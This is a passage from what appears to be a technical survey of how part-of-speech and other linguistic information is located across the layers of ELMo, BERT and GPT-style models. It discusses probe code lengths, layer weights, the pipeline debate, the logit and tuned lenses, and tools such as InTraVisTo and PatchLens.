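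Voita and Titov applied both versions of the code-length measure to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's data and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The code lengths here are in thousands of bits and come from the version that uses blocks. Layer 0 is the embeddings. The other version explicitly counts the probe's parameters in the code length, and its results follow the same pattern.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, POS tags | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, POS tags | Code length, random labels |
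|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

Sending the roughly 950,000 training tags without any model would take about 5.5 bits each, or 5.2 million bits. Using the layer 1 vectors reduces this to 96,000 bits, about a tenth of a bit per word. At layer 0, accuracy is higher on the random labels than on the real tags, so selectivity is negative, but the random labels require a code almost twice as long. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison at this layer with ten probe designs, and the random labels had higher accuracy in eight of them but never a shorter code.

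They also retrained the probes with different random seeds. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%, but with another the scores were 97.38% and 97.48%. A single run is therefore not enough to rank layers whose accuracies differ by one or two tenths of a point, and BERT's layers 6 and 7 differ by only 0.03 points. The code lengths of layers 1 and 2, however, stayed well apart across all five seeds.

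Voita and Titov also used a different corpus to test a version of ELMo with random weights everywhere above the embeddings. Accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the code length rose from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. The code was 24,000 bits longer at layer 2 than at layer 1 in the trained model but the same length at both layers in the random version, so this difference must come from what ELMo learned and not from depth alone.

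ELMo's first layer thus ranks above its second by code length but below it by selectivity. Voita and Titov regard code length as the more reliable measure, and it is more stable, but it does not remove the advantage that Hewitt and Liang were worried about. If words are easy to recognise at layer 1, a probe can learn the usual tags of common words there from few examples, which also shortens the code. Code length measures how easily a probe can get the tags from a layer by any route, including recognising the word. It therefore remains unsettled which of the two layers better represents grammatical category apart from word identity.

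## Learned layer weights and the claim that BERT follows a pipeline

A bar chart of learned layer weights comes from one probe trained on a mixture of all the layers, not from a separate probe for each. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used such charts as part of their evidence for the much-cited claim that BERT's layers represent the steps of older language-processing software in the same order. That software first tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, found names, worked out who did what to whom, and finally decided which expressions referred to the same thing.

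### Mixing all layers into one vector

Let $\mathbf{h}_{i,\ell}$ be the hidden vector of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, where layer 0 is the input embeddings and $L$ is the last layer. The probe for a given task receives the mixture

$$\mathbf{m}_i = \gamma \left( s_0 \mathbf{h}_{i,0} + s_1 \mathbf{h}_{i,1} + \dots + s_L \mathbf{h}_{i,L} \right)$$

The layer weights $s_0, \dots, s_L$ come from a softmax over one learned number per layer, and the factor $\gamma$ scales the whole mixture. Training adjusts these numbers together with the probe while BERT stays frozen. For the 24-layer version of BERT, this adds only 26 parameters. The same weights apply to every word of every sentence.

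Tenney and colleagues summarise the weights by their centre of gravity, which is the average layer number, with each layer counted according to its weight:

$$C = 0 \cdot s_0 + 1 \cdot s_1 + 2 \cdot s_2 + \dots + L \cdot s_L$$

Very different charts can have the same centre. Here are two made-up sets of weights for layers 0 to 3:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
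| Probe A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| Probe B | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 1.7 |

For probe A, the sum is 0 + 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.7, which is a fair summary because most of the weight is on layer 2. The sum for probe B is also 1.7 (0 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 1.65), but layers 1 and 2 have almost no weight.

Tenney and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights from a uniform distribution, and treat a high value as a sign that a few layers hold the information. The divergence doesn't show where those layers are, so the difference between probes A and B is visible only in the bars. The divergence is 0.43 bits for A and 0.82 bits for B, so B counts as more concentrated even though its weight is at opposite ends of the model.

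### Adding one layer at a time

The weights come from the training data and do not show how many layers the probe needs to label a word correctly. For this, Tenney and colleagues use cumulative scoring. They train one probe on layer 0 alone, another on a mixture of layers 0 and 1, another on layers 0 to 2, and so on, and score each on held-out text. The gain from layer $\ell$ is

$$g_\ell = F_\ell - F_{\ell-1}$$

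where $F_\ell$ is the score of the probe with access to layers 0 to $\ell$. The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

$$E = \frac{1 \cdot g_1 + 2 \cdot g_2 + \dots + L \cdot g_L}{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_L}$$

Suppose the scores for layers 0 to 3 are 89, 94, 95 and 96. The gains are 5, 1 and 1, so the expected layer is (1 × 5 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1) / 7, or about 1.4. This is roughly the average layer at which the probe first labels a word correctly, excluding words it labels correctly from the embeddings and words it never labels correctly.

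Tenney and colleagues call this a "pseudo" expectation because their score (F1, which balances missed labels against wrong ones) is not an average over examples. Negative gains can also make the expected layer earlier than any layer in the sum. If the scores were 89, 94, 94 and 93, the gains would be 5, 0 and −1, and the expected layer would be (5 − 3) / 4 = 0.5. Tenney and colleagues did find that scores sometimes fell when they added the last one or two layers, which they attribute to overfitting by the probe.

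A little algebra turns the expected layer into a different sum:

$$E = \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} \frac{F_L - F_k}{F_L - F_0}$$

Each term is the share of the total gain that is still missing after layer $k$, so a small shortfall that lasts for many layers can raise the expected layer considerably. If 90% of the gain came at layer 1 and the other 10% at layer 21, the expected layer would be 3, even though the score does not change there.

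### Where the two measures place parts of speech

Tenney and colleagues applied both measures to the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, trained on lower-cased English. They used eight tasks:

- part-of-speech tagging
- constituents, such as noun phrases
- dependencies, the grammatical relations between pairs of words
- entities, or types of name
- semantic roles, or who did what to whom
- coreference, whether two expressions refer to the same thing
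- semantic proto-roles, finer properties of a participant in an event
- relations between two nouns, such as an object and its destination

The probe receives only the vectors of the words it has to label (a single token in part-of-speech tagging), so any information about the rest of the sentence must come from BERT.

Part-of-speech tagging comes earliest by both measures, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. But the measures highlight different layers, so where the information appears to be depends on which one is plotted. In the 24-layer model, the gains for many tasks are highest in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights are concentrated in layers 9 to 20.

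Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since the probe can label many cases from shallow statistics, while harder examples need more layers. They also observe that the highest weights tend to fall on, or just after, the last layers that still improve the score. Because the probe must use the same mixture for every word, it makes sense that training would favour layers where the hard cases are also settled, provided that the easy ones are still readable there. The two charts are then compatible, but neither identifies a single layer for parts of speech.

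The embeddings alone gave the correct tag for 89% of words, so BERT's layers can improve the result for only about 11%. The expected layer for tagging describes only where in BERT the probe gets some of those 11% right.

The order of tasks was much the same in the 12-layer model, and each task's most important layers were at roughly the same relative depth. Tenney and colleagues present the work as exploratory and warn that finding a pattern does not show how BERT uses it. They also chart how the probes' predictions for single sentences change across layers, and these changes often depart from the average order.

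### Why a weight is not a contribution

Tenney and colleagues interpret a higher weight as evidence that the layer contains more information about the task. But, as with attention weights, a layer's contribution to the mixture also depends on the length of its vector.

Suppose two layers both mark verbs with a positive number and nouns with a negative one. The first uses +1 and −1, and the second uses +10 and −10. If a probe gives the layers weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a verb receives 0.9 from the first layer and 1.0 from the second. The contributions are nearly equal, although the bar chart of weights shows a ratio of nine to one. Multiplying each weight by the typical length of that layer's vectors would correct for this only roughly, because a vector's length may come mostly from coordinates that the probe ignores.

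*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) measured vector lengths in BERT and in XLNet, a related model that learns to predict words in shuffled orders. BERT's vectors stay about the same length throughout, but XLNet's embeddings are far shorter than the vectors in its later layers. *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations* (Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues, 2020) had found large weights on XLNet's embeddings in a coreference task. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that these weights compensated for the short vectors, so they don't measure how much information the embeddings contain.

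Toshniwal and colleagues' appendix supports this caution. They replaced the learned weights with a plain average of the layers and compared the scores, which were mostly between 90 and 93. XLNet's score fell by only 0.1 points on average, although its learned weights were sharply peaked in some versions. The large version of BERT lost about 0.3 points, and SpanBERT, another variant, lost 1.0. A tall bar in a plot of the weights can therefore reflect a choice that hardly affects the score. This is expected where neighbouring layers hold nearly the same vectors, because moving weight between them then barely changes the mixture. Residual additions make such similarity more likely.

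Fayyaz and colleagues suggest rescaling the vectors before mixing them, or dropping the mixture and measuring each layer separately by Voita and Titov's code length. They measured layers separately for dependencies and four other tasks, but not for POS tagging. Dependency labels had the shortest code at layer 8 in BERT and layer 6 in XLNet, counting the embeddings as layer 0. ELECTRA, which learns to detect replaced words, keeps more of this kind of information in its upper layers than either. The vector-length problem is mild in BERT, so it does not overturn Tenney and colleagues' results, but it seriously hinders comparisons of layer weights between models.

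### Dutch text, one tag at a time

de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the analysis on Dutch with two 12-layer models: BERTje, trained on Dutch only, and mBERT. They used four tasks, including tagging on two corpora from different genres. Layer 0 is again the embeddings.

The weights for tagging were largest in layers 5 to 9 and had nearly the same shape on both corpora. They formed smooth curves across the layers, which De Vries and colleagues take as a sign that the weights reflect something real, because the probe is trained without information about which layers are adjacent. The weights peaked earlier in mBERT than in BERTje on every task, and BERTje's embeddings got more weight than mBERT's. De Vries and colleagues suggest that mBERT's embeddings are more ambiguous because many languages share the same word pieces.

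Fayyaz and colleagues distrust this kind of comparison of weights between models. De Vries and colleagues also trained single-layer probes, which show a smaller difference. For nouns, verbs and other open classes (those that readily gain new words), average performance peaks at layer 6 in BERTje, and layer 6 is also among the peak layers in mBERT.

The single-layer probes are more informative about individual tags. There were 26 of them, one for each of the 13 layers of each model, and for 85% of the test words all 26 were correct. De Vries and colleagues studied the 1,720 words that at least one probe got wrong. On these words, the tags follow different courses:

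| Tags | Performance with depth |
|---|---|
| Closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns | rises for about six layers, then levels off |
| Nouns and proper nouns | rises quickly, then stays fairly stable, with some decline in BERTje |
| Verbs | keeps rising for more layers than for nouns |
| Adjectives and adverbs | rises, then clearly declines |

The kinds of error also change between layers. Probes on the first six layers more often mistook verbs and adverbs for determiners, while those on the last six more often confused nouns and proper nouns with adjectives. A single curve or set of weights for "part of speech" averages over these differences. De Vries and colleagues selected words that at least one probe got wrong, so the curves describe difficult cases and exaggerate how much tagging as a whole changes between layers.

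### Where context first helps

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, separate easy words from hard ones in another way, by testing words that have their usual tag separately from words that do not, such as "can" used as a main verb. They probe BERT models for seven languages, each with 12 layers above the embeddings, and average the results over ten random seeds.

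They compare the layer with the highest accuracy with the layer that brings the largest gain over the one before it. To measure this gain, they give a probe the concatenated vectors of two neighbouring layers and subtract the accuracy of a probe on the lower layer alone. The first probe therefore still has access to any information the upper layer has lost.

| | Words with their usual tag | Words with another tag |
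|---|---|---|
| Layer with highest accuracy, average of seven models | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| Layer with largest gain, average of seven models | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Share of all gains in layers 1 to 3 | 75.7% | 76.5% |

Tagging accuracy peaks at a later layer for words with unusual tags than for other words, as the pipeline idea would suggest, but the largest gain for these words comes slightly earlier. A word's vector first takes in information from its neighbours at the first layer, and this helps most with words whose usual tag is wrong. Later layers add smaller improvements, so accuracy keeps rising for a while. Tenney and colleagues found the same split between early gains and late weights, but here it appears for tagging alone and without any layer weights.

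The results also differ a lot between models. Accuracy on unusual tags peaks at layer 4 in the Finnish model and at layer 11 in the German one. The first three layers account for 52% of the gains on unusual tags in the Turkish model and 90% in the Hebrew one. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained each probe on 1,000 sentences, so some of this variation may be noise, but they conclude that the order of tasks is not robust.

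### Testing the order of the tasks

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) asked whether Tenney and colleagues' numbers support a pipeline. They numbered the eight tasks in pipeline order and correlated this order with several statistics for the 24-layer model.

| Statistic for each task | Correlation with pipeline order | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity of the weights | 0.319 | 0.44 |
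| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| Distance of the gains from a uniform spread | −0.869 | 0.005 |
| How steadily the gains shrink with depth | −0.793 | 0.02 |

The correlation for the centre of gravity is weak, and with only eight tasks it could easily be due to chance. One cause of the weakness is that Tenney and colleagues found nearly uniform weights for semantic proto-roles and relations, two tasks near the end of the pipeline. Uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 have their centre of gravity at layer 12, so these tasks cannot come out as the deepest.

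The expected layer, by contrast, follows the pipeline almost perfectly. Niu and colleagues still reject it as evidence, for two reasons. First, the gains for the last three tasks are spread over nearly the whole model. Equal gains at all 24 layers would give an expected layer of 12.5, even though layer 12 contributed no more than any other layer. The expected layer may therefore rank tasks by how spread out their gains are rather than by depth. The third row of the table fits this reading, since gains are more evenly spread the later a task comes in the pipeline. Second, layer numbers only put the layers in order. The step from layer 1 to layer 2 may not be as large as the step from layer 20 to layer 21, so Niu and colleagues consider averaging the numbers a fallacy.

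The first objection is convincing for the semantic tasks but weak for parts of speech. For the last row of the table, Niu and colleagues ranked the layers by gain, using the bars in the published chart, and compared this ranking with the order of the layers. A value of 1 would mean that every layer brought a smaller gain than the one before. Tagging scored 0.659, the highest of the eight tasks, and relations scored 0.261, the lowest. The gains for tagging are concentrated in the early layers, but every task has its largest gain within the first four layers, and six of the eight have it at layer 1. The second objection would rule out nearly every average depth in this literature, including some of Niu and colleagues' own figures.

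They find the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive, because it is equally consistent with all the layers carrying surface, syntactic and semantic information in parallel, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

The order also depends on the test examples. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, sorted the examples for seven of the tasks by how many tokens the words to be labelled span. In several tasks, longer spans had a higher expected layer. For spans of equal length, dependencies always had a lower expected layer than entities. But the order was reversed if the dependency test contained only spans of nine tokens or more and the entity test only spans of three to five. Changing the mix of lengths could produce 196 different orders of the seven tasks. Tagging was not one of the seven tasks, but its targets are single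 words, the shortest possible spans, so span length as well as grammar may help explain why it comes first in the pipeline.

The finding that parts of speech come first depends on how the order is measured, and a different method can put them last. Li and colleagues, whose prompting method appeared in the previous section, compared five tasks on GPT-2 small. A probe on mixed layers again put POS first, followed by constituents, semantic roles, entities and coreference. The prompting method has no layer weights, so they kept the 96 of the model's 144 attention heads that best preserved each task and took the average layer of those heads. The order was then semantic roles, coreference, constituents, entities and POS. The probe's order reflects which layers' vectors it uses, while the prompting order reflects which heads are needed to produce the label. Information for a task could well be readable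 in early layers even if the model depends on later heads to name the answer at the end of a prompt.

The pipeline idea still has support. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) partly confirms it with geometric methods. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) revive it without probes in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, although Penn also co-wrote the 2022 critique.

### An accuracy table redrawn as a heat map

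A 2019 study by Jawahar and colleagues was a second source of the pipeline claim. They trained probes on each layer of the 12-layer BERT, using ten tasks about whole sentences, none of them POS tagging. They summarised the results as surface information in the bottom layers, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. Niu and colleagues redrew the study's table of accuracies as a heat map with a column for each task. In each column, the best layer's cell shows its accuracy, and the other cells show how many percentage points lower their layers scored.

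| Group | Best layer for each task |
|---|---|
| Surface | sentence length 3, which words occur 4 |
| Syntactic | depth of the parse tree 6, top-level phrases 7, swapped neighbouring words 9 |
| Semantic | number of the subject 6, number of the object 7, tense 9, swapped clauses 9, replaced word 12 |

The heat map separates the surface tasks clearly, but the syntactic and semantic columns merge into one dark area in the middle and upper layers. The cells show percentage points, and the columns aren't individually rescaled to fill the colour range, so small differences in accuracy look small. Accuracy on tense, for example, differs by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11, so its "best layer" means very little.

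Niu and colleagues also measured how well the best layers agree with the claimed order, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. τ was 0.596 for all ten tasks and 0.269 without the surface tasks.

The low second figure depends partly on which tasks are labelled semantic. A reviewer objected that tense and the number of the subject or object are arguably syntactic, and Niu and colleagues agreed. If these three tasks are counted as syntactic, the two remaining semantic tasks peak at layers 9 and 12, and no syntactic task peaks later than layer 9. The evidence for the claimed order would then look stronger than their test suggests, but it would depend on two semantic tasks, and the differences between layers would be no larger.

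### GridLoc

Tenney and colleagues' layer weights are the same for every sentence, so they cannot show whether the useful layer varies between sentences. Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc to test this. At each layer of the 12-layer BERT, a small recurrent network reads all the token vectors and gives each token an attention weight. The probe uses these weights to combine the token vectors into one vector per layer. It then uses a second set of weights to combine the layer vectors into a single vector, which goes to a classifier. Both sets of weights are computed anew for each sentence. The first set can be drawn as a heat map with a row for each layer and a column for each token. Both sets are separate from BERT's own attention weights.

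GridLoc was trained on Jawahar and colleagues' ten tasks with 20 random seeds, and 30 rounds of training were recorded for each seed, giving 600 results per task. The most heavily weighted layers agreed moderately with the pipeline order across all ten tasks (τ = 0.503), but only slightly when the surface tasks were excluded (τ = 0.134).

The favoured layer also varied from sentence to sentence. In an example run, its standard deviation across test sentences was at least one layer in six of the ten tasks and reached 2.4 layers for tense. For spotting swapped neighbouring words, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another, and only the first run had a second cluster of sentences at layer 12. In another example, the weights did not settle until about the fifteenth round of training. A bar chart of layer weights from a single run can hide this variation, and one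 set of weights per task cannot show how sentences differ.

The choice of token was steadier. For nine of the ten tasks, the probe usually favoured the same token at every layer, and the token made sense: the verb or its ending for tense, or the subject noun for the subject's number. The exception was the task of predicting the depth of a sentence's parse tree. There, tokens of different categories received their greatest weight at different layers:

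| Tag | Tokens | Average layer of greatest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Preposition (ADP) | 11,129 | 3.19 |
| Verb | 18,277 | 5.03 |
| Pronoun | 16,120 | 6.68 |
| Punctuation | 23,402 | 7.18 |
| Noun | 19,077 | 7.33 |

The training labels contained only tree depths, so the probe cannot have learned this pattern from POS labels. Niu and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that BERT itself has linguistic knowledge. They also see it as a problem for the claim that BERT follows a pipeline, because categories from the same level of grammar appear at different layers.

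The table shows where a probe for tree depth gave words the most weight, which was layer 3 for prepositions and layer 7 for nouns. It does not show that BERT encodes these parts of speech at those layers. English prepositions are also a small set of very common words, so the probe could have learned to favour "of", "to" and "on" individually, without any general category. Comparing rare prepositions with common ones would help distinguish these explanations.

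GridLoc has some of the weaknesses that Niu and colleagues, who built it, criticise. It uses attention weights as evidence of where information lies, a practice they defend as generally reliable but other researchers dispute. The 3.19 and 7.33 are averages of layer numbers, and Niu and colleagues call such averaging a fallacy when Tenney and colleagues do it. All ten tasks assign one label per sentence, so the results do not show where a probe's attention weights would fall if it were trained to tag each word.

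## Layer-by-layer pictures of single sentences

Accuracy curves and layer weights average over thousands of words. Researchers also draw the labels for a single sentence at each layer. These pictures look most like a record of reasoning, because a wrong label in an early layer often changes to the right one in a later layer.

### Two sentences in BERT

Tenney and colleagues drew such charts for the 12-layer BERT. They took sentences from OntoNotes, a corpus annotated for five of their eight tasks, and recorded the predictions of their cumulative probes at each layer, from 0 (the embeddings) to 12. Each chart covers one label for one word or phrase. At every layer, a blue bar shows the probability of the correct label and an orange bar shows that of the most probable incorrect label.

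One sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "toronto" is a baseball team. The other begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "china today" is a broadcaster. Tenney and colleagues list the layers at which the predictions change on a conference poster:

| Words | Task | Change in prediction | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| toronto | semantic role | settles on the one acted upon | by 2–3 |
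| toronto | entity type | place to organisation | 3–7 |
| china today | part of speech of "today" | common noun to proper noun | 3–5 |
| china today | entity type | date to organisation | 4–5 |
| china today | semantic role | time of the event to the one acting | 6–9 |

Tenney and colleagues deliberately chose unusual sentences, because 89% of POS tags are already correct at layer 0 and most charts would show the same tall blue bar 13 times. They looked for cases where even the highest-scoring label had an average probability of 0.7 or less across the layers, and kept sentences with more than one such case. A label passes if its probability is 0.2 at the first five layers and 0.95 at the other eight, which averages 0.66, but not if it stays at 0.95. The filter favours labels whose probabilities change, and the published charts cover only some of the sentences that passed, so they can't show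 how often such changes happen. The text is also all lower case, which removes the capitals that would have marked "China Today" as a name.

Tenney and colleagues interpret the changes as BERT revising its decisions: it first identifies "toronto" as the thing that got smoked, then changes the entity type from a place to a team. They conclude that high-level information can help settle low-level decisions such as part of speech. But in the "china today" example, the tag changes before the semantic role, which is the ordinary pipeline order. An example in their appendix fits the conclusion better, because the probes identify another "today" as the title of a television show by layer 4, before its tag changes. In "petro basque spill", the tag of "basque" changes at layer 2 and the phrase label changes at layers 3 and 4. The order varies across these examples, and order alone doesn't show that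 one change caused another.

### Whether BERT changed or the probe did

The 13 bars come from 13 probes that Tenney and colleagues trained separately; BERT itself does not output a tag at any layer. At layer 0 the probe has only the embedding of "today", so it can do little better than give the word's usual tag. The "initial belief" that "today" is a common noun is therefore expected from any probe without context.

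Later changes may also come from the probes. Suppose the vector of "today" has two relevant coordinates, one for being a typical common noun and one for standing in a name, and both equal 2 at layers 3 and 4. The layer 3 probe gives them weights of 1 and 0.5, so common noun scores 2 and proper noun scores 1, which gives common noun a probability of 0.73. At layer 4 the name coordinate has become more reliable for other words in the training data, so the new probe learns weights of 0.5 and 1. The two scores swap, and the probability of common noun drops to 0.27. The chart shows a change of tag even though the vector of "today" is the same at both layers.

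One could tell the two explanations apart by training an ordinary probe on each layer alone, then giving the layer 3 vector to the layer 4 probe and the layer 4 vector to the layer 3 probe. The model's representation changed if the label depends on the vector, and the classifiers account for the change if it depends on the probe. The test could fail if a layer stores the same information in a different form, so it is best done between neighbouring layers. Training each probe several times would also show whether the change always comes at the same layer.

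Even a real change in the vector would show only that BERT encodes something different. To show that BERT revised a decision, one would have to alter the tag information in the vector for "today" and check whether later predictions change. Such tests can point to different layers than probes do. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) found that coarse tags were easy to recover throughout BERT, but when the words were left visible in the input, removing the tags hurt BERT's predictions most at layer 11.

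### The logit lens

GPT-2's final step converts the last hidden vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) applied this step to the vectors from earlier layers. This method, the "logit lens", gives a layer-by-layer picture of GPT-style models without a trained probe.

If $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the hidden vector after layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{u}_k$ is the update that layer $k$ adds to it, and $W_U$ is the output matrix, then

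$$\text{final scores} = \text{norm}\Big(\mathbf{h}_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} \mathbf{u}_k\Big)\, W_U \qquad\qquad \text{lens scores} = \text{norm}(\mathbf{h}_\ell)\, W_U$$

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The lens thus leaves out all the updates still to come.

This made-up model has three words and two-number vectors, and it omits the rescaling. After "They can", the hidden vector is (0.5, 1) at layer 1. Layer 2 adds (1, −1.5), which makes it (1.5, −0.5). Each word's score is the dot product of the hidden vector and that word's output vector.

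| Next word | Output vector | Score, layer 1 | Probability | Score, layer 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.67 | −1 | 0.01 |
| fish | (2, 0) | 1 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.37 |
| swim | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.09 | 3.5 | 0.62 |

The picture would show "the" at layer 1 and "swim" at layer 2.

nostalgebraist drew this as a grid for the 48-layer GPT-2, with a column for each token of a passage and a row for every other layer. Layer 0 is the first processing step. Each cell contains the top guess for the next token, its colour represents the score, and an outline marks agreement with the model's final guess. The passage came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "GPT-3, an", early guesses included "enormous" and "massive", where the text continues with "autoregressive". After "175" the guess was "million" and later a comma, but the correct word was "billion".

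nostalgebraist writes that the guesses tend to start as nonsense, then become shallow guesses ("words that are the right part of speech / register / etc"), and then improve, though some stages may be missing. "Enormous" is an example of a shallow guess, since it is an adjective like "autoregressive". The post doesn't include a count of how often early guesses have the right part of speech.

### Who supplies the part of speech

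The category in that remark belongs to the next word, whereas Tenney and colleagues' charts concern a word already in the sentence. The observer also supplies the category, since the lens produces only a list of words, which a person who knows English recognises as adjectives. GPT-2 could have learned which words tend to follow "an" without computing "adjective" as a separate step. Words that fit the same gap usually share a part of speech, so a model that predicts plausible words will mostly get the category right.

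Sometimes the observer can't supply the tag either. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, point out that all senses of a word share one row of the output matrix, so "bug", for example, gets a single score whether it means an insect or a software fault. Similarly, a cell containing "fish" in the made-up model would not show whether the guess was a noun or a verb.

An experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 distinguishes between using a part of speech and naming it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a variant called the Jacobian lens, which replaces all later layers with one matrix that gives the average effect of small changes in a layer's vectors on the final vectors. They gave the model a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When they asked for that word, the model answered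 "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the lens's top words. When they asked for the word's part of speech instead, words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents and uses the category in both cases, and that the question affects only whether the model is ready to name it. Their evidence that the model uses the category is that it chose an adjective, but it might have done so without any general category. The experiment does show that the absence of the word "adjective" from such a picture is not evidence that the model lacks the category.

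### The tuned lens

The logit lens assumes that every layer stores information in the form that the output step uses. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this assumption often fails. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often the input token at more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. Its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

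Their correction, the tuned lens, first passes the hidden vector through a learned translator, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $\mathbf{b}_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell \mathbf{h}_\ell + \mathbf{b}_\ell)$$

Training adjusts each translator so that the predictions match the model's own final predictions as closely as possible, without using human labels. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. Belrose and colleagues also took the hidden vectors of Pythia 410M and erased directions that influenced the lens's predictions. At layer 18, the directions that most influenced the lens generally also had the most influence on the model's output (rank correlation 0.89).

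*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) measures the pattern that nostalgebraist remarked on. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues gave several models 100,000 text openings for each category of next word and used spaCy, a separate program, to tag the word that the model finally predicted. They then used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which that word was the top guess. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, which each have 32 layers (numbered from 1), this was around layer 5 for determiners and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

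Word frequency may explain much of this difference. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, over 75% of top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of final predictions. Almost 80% of these early guesses later changed. A lens that guessed "the" at every early layer would match the final prediction early whenever that prediction was "the". Gupta and colleagues also connect the early determiners with frequency. To test whether the lens caused the bias, they trained one with a thousand times fewer updates for the most frequent token, and that token still dominated the early guesses. The category labels come from spaCy, so the result shows only when certain words become the top guess and is no evidence that the model assigns tags.

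The tuned lens has the same difficulty as Tenney and colleagues' probes, because each layer has its own trained translator. Belrose and colleagues found that translators usually work on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss, so swapping them between such layers is a practical check. A study by He and colleagues shows that such checks are necessary. They fitted two Jacobian lenses to one model, Ministral-3-8B, one on English text and the other on Chinese. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens on every prompt, although the hidden vectors were identical. Lenses refitted on text in the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer and miss intermediate steps, a natural risk of training it to match that answer.

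### InTraVisTo and PatchLens

Newer tools let people explore these grids without programming. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) displays a grid in which each column is a token position, each row is a layer, and darker cells mean higher probabilities. Users can decode the whole hidden vector or only what attention or the feed-forward network added to it. A second diagram shows estimated flows of information between these components.

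Brunello and colleagues chose not to train translators, so that the tool would work on any model. In models with separate input and output matrices, early vectors are easier to read with the input matrix and late ones with the output matrix. By default, the tool therefore blends the two:

$$W^{(\ell)} = \left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right) W_{\text{in}}^{\top} + \frac{\ell}{L}\, W_{\text{out}}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, and layer 0 is the input embeddings. The blend can change the displayed word even if the vector stays the same. Suppose a vector gives "can" a score of 4 and "swim" a score of 0 with the input matrix, and 0 and 4 with the output matrix. A quarter of the way up the layers, the blended scores are 3 for "can" and 1 for "swim". At three quarters they are 1 and 3, so the displayed word changes from "can" to "swim". Comparing the blended grid with one that uses a single matrix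 throughout would reveal such cases.

In their main demonstration, Brunello and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to reverse 13843234, and it wrote 43234381, swapping the 8 and the 3 near the end. At the position of the error, the feed-forward network's output four layers from the top decoded as "8", while the full hidden vector still decoded as "3". They suggest that the model had computed the right digit but failed to pass it on. When they inserted the embedding of "8", the model wrote the digits in the correct order but added an extra 3 at the end. This is weak support for their diagnosis, because putting the answer into a late layer could well produce that answer whatever had caused the mistake. They leave a proper causal analysis to future work.

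*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) combines a logit-lens grid with activation patching, which copies a hidden vector from one prompt into another. In the paper's example, a model completes a sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". Replacing one of its vectors with the layer 20 vector of "Tower" from a matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris". In the grid, the top word for that layer 20 vector was "France", and "Paris" was third. The top word in a cell can therefore be a poor guide to how patching in the vector will change the answer.

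Patching could test whether changing a word's part of speech affects the output, but it replaces the whole vector. Replacing the vector for the verb "fish" with the one for the noun "fish" would also transfer other information from the noun's sentence, so a change in the output could not be attributed to part of speech alone.

### Derivational Probing

*Derivational Probing* (2025) follows parse trees across layers instead of tags or guessed words. It compares small structures, such as a subject phrase, with the overall structure that links the main verb to its direct dependents. In "The concert caused a major stir", the link between "a" and "stir" is part of a small structure, while the links from "caused" to "concert" and "stir" form the overall structure.

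The method trains a structural probe on mixtures of layers 0 to $\ell$, for each layer $\ell$ in turn. The probe learns a matrix $B_\ell$ so that the distance between two words,

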